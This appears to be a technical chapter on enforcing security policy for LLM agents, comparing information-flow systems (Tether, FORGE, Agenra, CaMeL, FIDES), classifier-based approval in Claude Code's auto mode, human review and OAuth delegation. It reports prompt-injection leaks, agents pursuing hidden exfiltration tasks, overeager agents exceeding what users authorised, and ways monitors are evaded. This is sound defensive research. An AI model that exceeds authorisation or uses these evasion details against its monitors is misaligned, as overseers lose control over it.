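Shell commands and program code are the hardest arguments to judge. A tool that reads one customer's renewal date has a predictable effect, but a tool that runs code takes the text of a program as its argument, and that program may start other programs or load files the engine never receives. AgentSpec's rules search the code for risky operations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the code would make this more accurate, but no analysis can predict the behaviour of every program. It is safer to give the agent narrow tools and no shell or, if it needs to run code, to rely on the sandbox and kernel checks to limit what the code can do.

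The renewals assistant runs code to analyse the customer's record. If that code combines the list price and the discount into a single total, the email can reveal the discount without containing it, and the prohibition won't match.

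## Enforcing rules on data that passes through several steps

The renewals assistant can leak the discount through two permitted actions. Its code reads the customer's record and saves the discounted total, and the assistant then emails that total. To stop the email, the policy engine has to trace the total back to the discount the code used to compute it.

Schneider's two-state monitor would stop the email but would also block every other message. Information flow control gives each piece of data a security label and updates the labels as the data moves, so a rule can block the total and still let a public notice through.

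### Labels, joins and updates

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, set out a recent version of this bookkeeping, which builds on a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Their example uses four levels of secrecy:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

When a program combines data with different labels, the result gets the join of those labels (written ⊔), the lowest label that is at least as high as each of them. If the labels form a single scale, as in the old ADEPT system, the join is the highest of them.

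A second scale covers trust, with Untrusted ranked above Trusted because it is the more restrictive label. Each piece of data then carries a pair of labels, and the join works on each half separately. If the assistant combines the confidential part of a record with a note that a stranger typed into a web form, the result is

(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted).

The monitor stores a label σ(f) for each file f. It also stores a label T for the agent's context, meaning everything the model has received so far. Leaving out the labels that Tether also attaches to folders, the main updates are:

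| Action | Update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads file f | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) | The model now has the contents |
| The agent writes its own text to f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T | The text may draw on anything in the context |
| A program copies f to g | σ(g) becomes σ(f); T stays the same | The contents never reach the model |
| A program merges f and g into h | σ(h) becomes σ(f) ⊔ σ(g) | The result may reveal either source |
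| A program uploads f | None; a rule first checks T ⊔ σ(f) | The agent may have chosen the file because of something it read |

No update lowers T, so once the agent has read a Sensitive file, its context stays Sensitive for the rest of the session. Under the row on copying, however, an agent that only moves a confidential file can still send public messages afterwards.

These updates catch the total, because the code read the record before it wrote the result. But if the model reads the whole record, T becomes Sensitive and the assistant can't send even public fields such as the renewal date. The company can avoid this by labelling each field separately and giving the model only the public ones, or by allowing declassification, in which a trusted step lowers a label and somebody vouches for the result. Sistla and colleagues left declassification out of Tether because their test policy didn't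 need it, but a company with confidential and public data in the same record would probably need it.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 applied these ideas to agents that work through tool calls. One of them, CaMeL, keeps untrusted data out of the planning. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a plan-then-execute process that separates the choice of steps from the data those steps handle. In the renewals case, a model would write the plan from the account manager's request before anything opened the customer's record, so text planted in the notes field could not add a step.

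The planted text could still supply a bad value for an existing step, such as a false renewal date. CaMeL therefore also passes labels from one tool call to the next. A fixed plan presumably works better for renewals than for open-ended research, where each step depends on the previous result.

FIDES labels the agent's context, like T above, and lets its planner hide tool results from the model or reveal them. A hidden result does not necessarily raise the context's label. The policy forbids consequential calls when the context contains untrusted content, and forbids sending confidential data to a destination that is not authorised to receive it. An assistant that had read the outsider's note would therefore be blocked from sending the email, even if the note was harmless.

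Sistla and colleagues point out that both designs assume the effects of each tool are known in advance. The designs therefore don't suit tools that run code.

### FORGE's graph of causes

A context label merges everything the model has received into one value. FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues introduced in February 2026, instead keeps the history as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. Before an action runs, the monitor follows the arrows back from that action and applies rules to the earlier events it finds.

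The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which a rule can refer to itself. The team's main example amounts to this:

```
An event is TAINTED if it is untrusted input,
                    or if it depends on a TAINTED event.
An event is SECRET  if it is sensitive input,
                    or if it depends on a SECRET event.
DENY an external send that is both TAINTED and SECRET.
```

If an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction, opens a sensitive internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company, FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both files. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, FORGE would allow the email. Because the rule refers to itself, it can follow a chain of any length. The renewals company would have to drop the TAINTED condition, though, because it wants to protect the discount even when no attacker is involved.

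In a small test, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. Under each of three FORGE configurations, the agent leaked nothing in five trials and still completed the harmless version of the task.

The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. A log lists their events in a single order, even if an earlier event in one agent had no influence on another. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a system in which five agents look for links between drugs and health outcomes. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval in its current session before querying the US drug-label database. Across 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none, and blocked agents asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct with and without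 FORGE, which raised the mean time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

Within a single agent, the graph is imprecise because nobody can tell which parts of its input a model used. FORGE therefore treats every message in the input as having influenced the output. To recover some usefulness, it has a provenance policy that checks whether the user asked for the action and where the action's target came from. This policy can allow a call even after the agent has read untrusted content.

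The team used GPT-4o to compare this policy with its own implementation of the FIDES policy on AgentDojo. In all four rows below, the host also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence included in the benchmark.

| Additional defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
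| A model preselects the tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy, run in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The FIDES row may understate what FIDES can do, because a rival team wrote this version and ran it inside a different system. The preselection row compares less favorably for FORGE, because letting a model choose the permitted tools reduces usefulness much less and stops most of the attacks, although it guarantees nothing about the tools that remain. Most of the attacks that got past the two policies either succeeded through the agent's final written answer or were counted as successes even though FORGE had blocked the calls.

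FORGE's guarantee that its rules hold applies only if every action passes through its checks (complete mediation) and its graph contains every relevant event and dependency. Code that opens its own network connection can violate both conditions. In the team's tests on τ²-bench, the median check took less than one millisecond.

### Agenra's verified core

A correct policy is no use if the software that applies it has a bug. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, therefore wrote the part that decides on calls in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. Their main example resembles the renewals task. An agent may read a private report and send its public fields to a person called Alice, once. The August 2026 design combines four checks:

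- Only data labelled Public may leave. A trusted function selects the approved fields and marks its output Public, while the original report stays Confidential.
- The body of the email must come from that function. Other public text doesn't qualify, even if it is identical.
- The recipient must be the address returned by one designated directory lookup. If a later lookup gives a different address, the monitor cancels the permission for the rest of the task.
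- The agent gets one attempt, and a failed attempt uses it up.

The agent fills in these arguments with references to stored values, and the host retrieves the values, so the agent can't present the private report as the public summary. For renewals, the trusted function could output only the customer's name and renewal date. The discount could then reach the email only through a fault in that function, but the email would be close to a form letter.

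Shivakumar and colleagues prove that no permitted outside message can contain Confidential data unless a trusted function released it. The proof assumes that the original labels are right and that the system records every dependency. The running software satisfies a restricted form of the result. The proof does not cover the Python code that translates policies and carries out the calls, or the behaviour of the trusted function. If that function leaves the discount in its output, the discount can still be sent outside.

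A policy can also be incomplete. In the researchers' example, the origin check covers only the last step, so an attacker's text passes if the agent first runs it through the trusted function. The researchers closed this gap by adding a second rule on the function's input.

Limiting how many times a permission can be used also makes policies harder to change. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, and its second lets it delete file A once. It can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file, still for one deletion. If the monitor counts each deletion against the first permission that allows it, deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the agent can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A again under the second permission.

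Agenra can check whether a proposed change would break existing workflows before anyone installs it. In a test with 51 changes, it certified all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote those changes themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often real updates break workflows. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two preserves every workflow but allows a second email.

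### Tether's trial runs

Tether, which a team mainly from Google DeepMind and Google published in November 2026, is for agents that run shell commands. The text of a command often doesn't reveal which files it will touch, and running it to find out could do the damage. Tether runs it where the damage can be undone:

1. It starts the command in a disposable layer over the real file system. The command can read real files, but its changes go to a scratch area.
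2. It records the requests the command makes to the kernel, such as opening a file or connecting to a server.
3. A proxy on the machine holds each outgoing network request.
4. Tether translates the recorded requests into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file".
5. A policy engine written in Lean checks the actions and updates the labels. If the rules permit everything so far, the proxy forwards the request. When the command finishes, Tether either applies the file changes or discards them.

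The layer can undo file changes but not a network request that the proxy has already forwarded, so the decision on each request must come before the proxy forwards it. Programs that the command leaves running in the background are paused until the decision is made, and the policy can forbid them.

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the labels with an agent that may send status reports to GitHub's servers but must not send a sensitive list of the company's own servers:

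| Step | What the command does | Label of the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads the status report | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copies the server list over the report | Public, then Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Runs the same upload command as step 1 | Sensitive | Deny |

A rule that applies to one action at a time can't distinguish step 3 from step 1. The label follows each copy of the list, so the agent can't remove it by routing the list through a temporary file. A second report made from a public template stays Public, so the agent can still upload it.

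Rules that check a log of past actions can handle the simple case. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS introduced in August 2026, can deny an upload if an earlier call copied the server list to the file being uploaded. But Dogwood keeps no label for each file, so its rules have to list every route the data could take. According to Sistla and colleagues' analysis, if there are *m* ways to copy a file, covering every route of up to *k* copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. With three ways and up to three copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns, and none of them matches a route with four copies. A single broad rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the server list, but it would also block the report made from the public template.

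Tether labels data conservatively. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

The team proved seven properties of its 24-rule test policy for action sequences of any length, including that Secret data never reaches an outside server. The proofs apply to the translated actions and don't show that Tether translates real commands correctly. The team checked the translation separately with generated programs and an attacking agent.

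### Tether's results

The researchers replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, two benchmarks for programming and system administration agents. The agent did only its assigned task in the harmless runs, but also pursued a hidden task, such as stealing data, in the harmful ones. They ran the same recordings through Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions before they run. They tested auto mode with its default rules alone and with Tether's policy added as text.

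| Benchmark and system | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, auto mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, auto mode with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena, Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena, auto mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
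| LinuxArena, auto mode with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both, Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Both, auto mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Both, auto mode with policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line doesn't show what a script will do. With the written policy, it also applied the list of permitted servers inconsistently and could reach different verdicts on the same run. Tether has an advantage here because it observes effects and applies its rules the same way each time.

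The comparison still favours Tether in two ways. The table includes only runs whose actions Tether can model, so the ones it can't handle don't count against it. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs and don't report testing it on a separate set. Although they set each task's labels from its description, without information about the hidden tasks, a company should expect a lower score with a new policy on unfamiliar work. On LinuxArena, some companies might reasonably prefer auto mode with the policy, which missed two attacks but blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether.

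Tether's 74 false positives had three causes:

- In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected system file that the task hadn't mentioned, for instance while installing software.
- In 17, it ran a broad search that opened secret files. Tether assumed that the agent had read them and blocked what came next.
- In 7, it contacted a server that the task hadn't declared.

Sistla and colleagues consider the first and last groups correct denials that could become questions to the user. On that view, only 17 of 1,590 harmless runs (about 1%) are tracking errors, but the user is interrupted either way.

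Blocking even 4.7% of harmless runs is a lot when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 runs would include 100 attacks. At its measured rates, Tether would block all 100, along with about 4,650 harmless runs, so only about 2% of its blocks would be attacks. People who review such blocks all day are likely to stop reading them, as Claude Code's users did with its permission prompts.

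### Runs that Tether can't judge

The researchers estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need someone or something to judge their content. For example, an agent might insert harmful code into a file it has permission to edit. Data flow rules don't apply in that case because no label changes and no data goes anywhere forbidden.

Another 36.3% and 71.5% of runs involve background processes or databases, which Tether doesn't yet model. It can detect these operations, but it can only block all of them. The renewals assistant then couldn't work, because it starts every task with a database query. The researchers suggest labelling data inside the database as a future extension. They also left out runs that they couldn't replay, for example because an outside service was missing.

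Tether also needs work before production use. It decrypts web traffic only for the simulated servers in the tests, and its method of recording kernel requests slowed the experiments. Like any monitor of single runs, it can't fully control information that an agent reveals indirectly, for example by taking an action only if a secret has a certain value.

### Missing context in recorded attacks

Labels and history rules need a trustworthy record of earlier steps. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues examined whether existing benchmarks provide one. They replayed recorded runs through a monitor for temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. Each of their five general rules required approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money.

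On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o but also 29.3% of its harmless runs. They also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark of harmful sequences in which each call is harmless on its own. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for selecting runs to review but not for blocking actions.

The logic could express more precise rules, but the recordings lacked the information needed to check them. AgentDojo gives the agent a single user message at the start, so nobody can approve anything later, and a rule that requires approval flags every risky action. In STAC, an approval came before the harmful step in only 0.6% of the attacks. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which the user keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of runs contained an approval before a change. None of the three attack collections in the study recorded the time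 of each event, so the team had to write its own logs to test rules with deadlines.

Adding history to the rules reduced false alarms but also lowered detection. One rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient hadn't appeared in earlier account data. It cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates are rough because there were only 25 harmless banking runs, but they also fell across the other models. A similar rule for email recipients cut false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

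An attacker can also target the history. When the researchers planted a line that looked like an account or directory record, the rules accepted the attacker as a known contact in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged email runs. They fixed this by accepting a contact only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The evasion rate fell to zero, with no change in detection or false alarms. An attacker who controls the directory could still get through, and Agenra's designated lookup also depends on the directory being trustworthy.

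The study replayed old runs without blocking anything, so it can't show how an agent would respond to a denial. But in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough for an enforcement point to intervene.

### The work of labelling

All of these guarantees depend on labels or facts that somebody supplied. Tether's test policy treats files as Public unless a rule says otherwise, and allows actions that no rule covers. If the company forgets to label an export of the customer table, Tether will track it as Public and let it leave. Treating every unlabelled file as Sensitive would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny by default, but would block more harmless work.

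After the first set of labels is written, somebody has to add new fields, tools and destinations as the system changes. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to draft and revise their policy, then checked it against the seven properties. They note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a Linux system that restricts programs by label. Palumbo and colleagues also used a model to translate written rules into Datalog, but they warn that it may omit or distort a condition, so people have to check the result.

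The renewals assistant is a comparatively good candidate for fine-grained tracking because most of its confidential data comes from one database and it has one main exit, the call to the mailing agent. The company can label the database's columns once, give the model only the fields it needs for the email, and let sandbox code handle the other fields under their labels. A general office agent that reads everyone's files and writes to anyone would need far more labels, and its context would soon be labeled Sensitive. For such an agent, narrower access or separate sessions will probably achieve more than finer tracking.

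Even if every piece of data is labelled correctly, other controls are needed to catch some errors. If the assistant writes the wrong renewal date in an email, the email still passes every label check because it contains only Public data.

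## Sending uncertain actions to a classifier or a person

A check against the sales database can catch a wrong renewal date, but other mistakes depend on what somebody meant. Suppose the account manager tells the renewals assistant to "get this renewal sorted", and the assistant drafts an email offering the customer three extra months at the old price. The email is addressed to the right person and contains nothing confidential, so the rules allow it. But deciding whether the account manager authorised the offer takes judgement.

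A fixed rule also can't settle cases in which a normally allowed action doesn't fit the user's request, or a normally blocked one does. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guard models on this problem with 40 scenarios, each of which presents one operation in four authorisation contexts. A rule that considers only the operation gives the same answer in all four. Sometimes even the context doesn't settle whether to allow an action, as in Errico's example of an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window.

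A company can send uncertain actions to a second model, which judges whether they fit the request, or to a person, who approves or refuses them. A model can check thousands of actions cheaply, but nobody can rule out mistakes in advance. A person may know things that aren't recorded in any software, but is slow and tires easily of repetitive reviews.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of using a second model in this way. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in a health-data configuration, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions without a user interface still start with manual approval.

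Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account from March 2026, explains how the software treats different tool calls:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do calls that the user's settings always allow, although auto mode suspends settings it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run any code.
- Writes inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
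- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A fast pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower pass reasons about the same input and makes the decision.

A company's own prohibitions still apply. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that the classifier runs after any rules that deny an action or require a prompt.

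The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because planted text usually arrives in them. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user authorised to try to finish the task. A version that received only the tool calls missed fewer of these actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

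If the renewals assistant ran under auto mode, the classifier would receive the account manager's request and the draft email but not the customer's record. It could flag the three extra months, but it couldn't check the renewal date. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's input but doesn't block anything.

The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't cover deleting branches on a shared server. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or ends the run if there is no user.

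Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now also receives some facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic also introduced "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside, which the classifier should refuse even if the user requests them. These might have stopped the phishing exercise in which an employee pasted in the harmful instruction, but a model still has to recognise that a transfer would send secrets outside.

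### Anthropic's figures and the outside tests

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The fast pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the slower pass reduced this to 0.4%. However, adding the slower pass also raised the share of real overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a test of 52 such actions. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

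Nine misses in a sample of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

Sistla and colleagues measured 91.6% caught and 9.7% false positives when they compared auto mode with Tether. The false-positive rates look far apart mainly because Anthropic counted single actions and the Tether team counted whole runs. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, independently of the rest, a run of 25 actions has a

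1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 9.5%

chance of at least one false block. The tasks differed too, and the Tether team's own rate was six times higher on one benchmark than on the other. The hidden tasks in the harmful runs often gave a monitor several chances to catch them. The higher catch rate is therefore no evidence that auto mode has improved since March.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode by giving an agent 128 requests with a clear goal but a vague target, extent or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, far more than Anthropic's 17%, a gap that Ji and colleagues attribute to the different workload. Of all 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project folder. Agents often edited a file directly when the usual command was unavailable. Among the actions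 the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. A company can prevent some of the misses with fixed rules for sensitive files in the project, but the classifier would still have trouble with vague requests.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of the result.

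### Judging a command by its effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps explain why, in the Tether comparison, auto mode missed attacks hidden in scripts. A standard command for clearing old build files and recompiling a program deletes whatever a separate file in the project specifies, which is temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

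The Caper system runs each command once in a container without network access and holds back the output. It then gives a model the user's task, the conversation and a short report that includes changed files, attempted connections and any credentials the command read. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and sends the agent the reason. Tether does similar trial runs but uses fixed rules instead of a model to decide.

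The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Who approves | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Model with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
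| Model that predicts the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A model that only reads the conversation can avoid much of the harm by being suspicious, but it then also blocks most of the harmless twins. Observing an action's effects helps with this problem, while predicting them doesn't, because the twins differ only in what the tool does. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the table doesn't show the error rate of Anthropic's own product. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same approving model.

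The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. However, the method can't test sending an email, which matters for the renewals assistant, because a sent email can't be taken back. A tool could also detect the sandbox and delay its harmful behavior, and neither of the study's benchmarks included an attacker who tried this.

### What the error rates mean when harm is rare

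The table assumes that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and applies Anthropic's published rates. The full system caught 83% of harmful actions with a 0.4% false positive rate, while the fast pass alone caught 93.4% with an 8.5% false positive rate.

| | Fast pass alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 849 | 40 |
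| Share of stopped actions that are harmful | 1.1% | 17% |

The full system stops about 48 actions, and roughly one in six of them is harmful. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, that share would drop to about one in 49, even though the classifier would be no worse.

Forty false stops are tolerable if the agent usually finds another way, as Anthropic says Claude does. If every stop went to a person, the full system would send about 48 requests and the fast pass alone about 860. Adding the slower pass is therefore worth the extra missed action in most settings, but a company might prefer the fast pass alone for the few operations it could never undo.

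The classifier's misses also accumulate. An agent making 200 calls a minute takes 10,000 actions in 50 minutes. A classifier that misses one or two harmful actions in that time is a useful filter, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard for a production database.

### How well people review agents

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts in the figures Anthropic published in August, up from about 93% in its earlier data. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

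Anthropic found in its usage data that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. This can suit programming, where version control can restore a damaged file. It doesn't suit the renewals assistant, because the account manager would notice a bad email only after the customer had received it.

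*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research that found people pay less attention to warnings the more often they appear. The largest controlled test with a coding agent is Anthropic's own. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

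The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits approval fatigue, although the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. It is more troubling that even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts won't be enough if the prompts stay the same. The testers had none of their own code at stake and might have been more careful with their own production systems. Obviously dangerous commands also suit a classifier, and the study didn't test decisions that depend on something only the user knows.

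*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for instance because it showed a routine-looking command that ran a script with unknown contents.

### When and how to ask a person

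Human approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, could do serious harm if wrong, and have effects the reviewer can understand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections will be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read proposals they can understand.

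The account manager can judge an offer of three extra months but is poorly placed to judge the code that analyses the customer's record, so the company should ask about the offer and run the code in the sandbox without asking. It could also ask for one approval of the whole plan, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as a way to reduce fatigue. But the plan may not contain the final text of the email, so an unusual offer would still need a separate request.

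The approval request should show what the action would actually do. For the renewal email, it should show the full text, the recipient and anything unusual, such as a new address or a price that differs from the contract. The host should build the display from the tool call and company records, not from the agent's summary. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made users approve something different from what then ran. For shell commands, a report like Caper's gives the reviewer much more information than the command line.

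An approval should cover only the exact action shown to the person. The host can compute a cryptographic hash of the tool, the arguments and the account when the person approves, then compute it again just before the call. If the two hashes differ, the host has to ask again. Each approval should work only once, because a "don't ask again" button on one email lets the agent send later emails that nobody has read.

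For shell commands, the fingerprint should include the files that the command runs, as far as the host can identify them, as well as the arguments. If a script changes after approval, the same command can do something else. Caper avoids this problem by keeping the result it inspected instead of running the command again.

Approvals should also expire. An offer that was right on Monday may be wrong by Thursday if the customer has signed a new contract. An approval should probably last a few minutes for a command and a working day for a renewal email. If nobody responds to a request, it should count as refused, as with Errico's deferred actions.

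None of these limits binds the mailing agent at the second company, which could still reword the approved email before sending it.

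## Passing identity and permission from one platform to another

The mailing agent's company can respect the account manager's approval only if some record of it arrives with the request. Its platform has to establish four things before it acts:

- which agent is asking, so that it can refuse one it doesn't recognise;
- which user the agent is working for, because the agent shouldn't gain rights that the user lacks;
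- which task the request belongs to, here one customer's renewal;
- what limits apply, such as one email to one address within the next hour.

The sales database needs the same information before it returns a record, and in many deployments it gets much less.

### Shared accounts and copied tokens

The easiest way to connect agents to a database is to give them all one service account. The database then receives the same account name no matter who started the work, so it can't apply the account manager's own limits, and it can't log which agent ran a query or for whom. Replacing a stolen key also interrupts every agent that uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about keys that never change or that several agents share. They want each agent to have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

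Another shortcut is to give the agent a copy of the user's access token, the credential a program presents in place of a password. The database can then apply the user's limits, but the agent can do everything the user can, and its actions are logged as the user's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* calls this impersonation, because the receiving system can't distinguish the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the receiving system receives both identities.

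Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for that session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own token. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend. Delegation is one such blend, and it has had a published standard since 2020.

### What an access token contains

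OAuth is a family of standards that lets one program use another on a user's behalf without the user's password. An authorisation server issues the access token, and the system that holds the data accepts or refuses it. Many tokens are short signed records, so the receiving system can detect any alteration. A good token for the assistant's database query would contain roughly this:

```
issuer:    the company's authorisation server
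subject:   the account manager
actor:     the renewals assistant
audience:  the sales database
scope:     customers.read
details:   customer 4417 only
expires:   five minutes after issue
```

The subject is the person whose rights are in use, and the actor is the program using them. The audience is the system that should accept the token, so if the mailing company checks this field, it will reject a token meant for the database. The scope lists the kinds of operation the token permits. The expiry time limits how long a stolen copy works. This matters because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use.

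A short expiry protects much less against an agent that misuses its own token, because an agent making 200 calls a minute can make 1,000 calls in five minutes.

### How a token exchange works

When the account manager logs in, the assistant's host receives a token that identifies them to the assistant. That token has the wrong audience for the database. The standard by Jones and colleagues, known as RFC 8693, defines how the host can trade it for a suitable one:

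1. The host sends the account manager's token to the authorisation server as the subject token, and the assistant's own credential as the actor token. It also states which service it wants to call and with what scope.
2. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this user. The subject token can include a field that names an authorised actor.
3. If the request complies with its policy, the server issues a new token for the database that identifies both parties.
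4. The host sends the new token with its query. The database checks the signature, audience, expiry and scope, then looks up what the user and the agent may read.

The standard requires an exchange request to include the subject token, but the actor token, audience and scope are optional. Without an actor token, the exchange can only result in impersonation. If a request lists several services, every scope applies at every service, so three scopes at four services amount to 12 permissions. Each operator also decides whether a program must prove its identity to request an exchange, and where this isn't required, someone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

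Cancelling the account manager's original token after the exchange doesn't by itself cancel the new one, which makes it harder to stop an agent quickly.

### Three limits on one query

Suppose the account manager may read 5,000 customer records, the company has approved the assistant for 800, and this renewal needs one. If *U*, *A* and *T* are the sets of records that the user, the agent and the task allow, the assistant should be able to read only

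U ∩ A ∩ T,

the records in all three sets. Here that is a single record. The database has to check *U* as well as *A*, because some of the 800 may belong to customers whom this account manager isn't allowed to see.

| How the assistant connects | Whom the database can identify | Records within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account | Everything the account may read, perhaps every customer |
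| Copy of the user's token | The account manager | 5,000 |
| Exchanged token with scope "customers.read" | Both | At most 800 |
| The same token, limited to customer 4417 | Both, and the task's limit | 1 |

If text planted in the notes field causes the assistant to look up other customers, the assistant can reach 4,999 extra records in the second case, up to 799 in the third and none in the fourth. The figure for the third case also depends on the assistant's limit of 800 being recorded where the database or the authorisation server can apply it.

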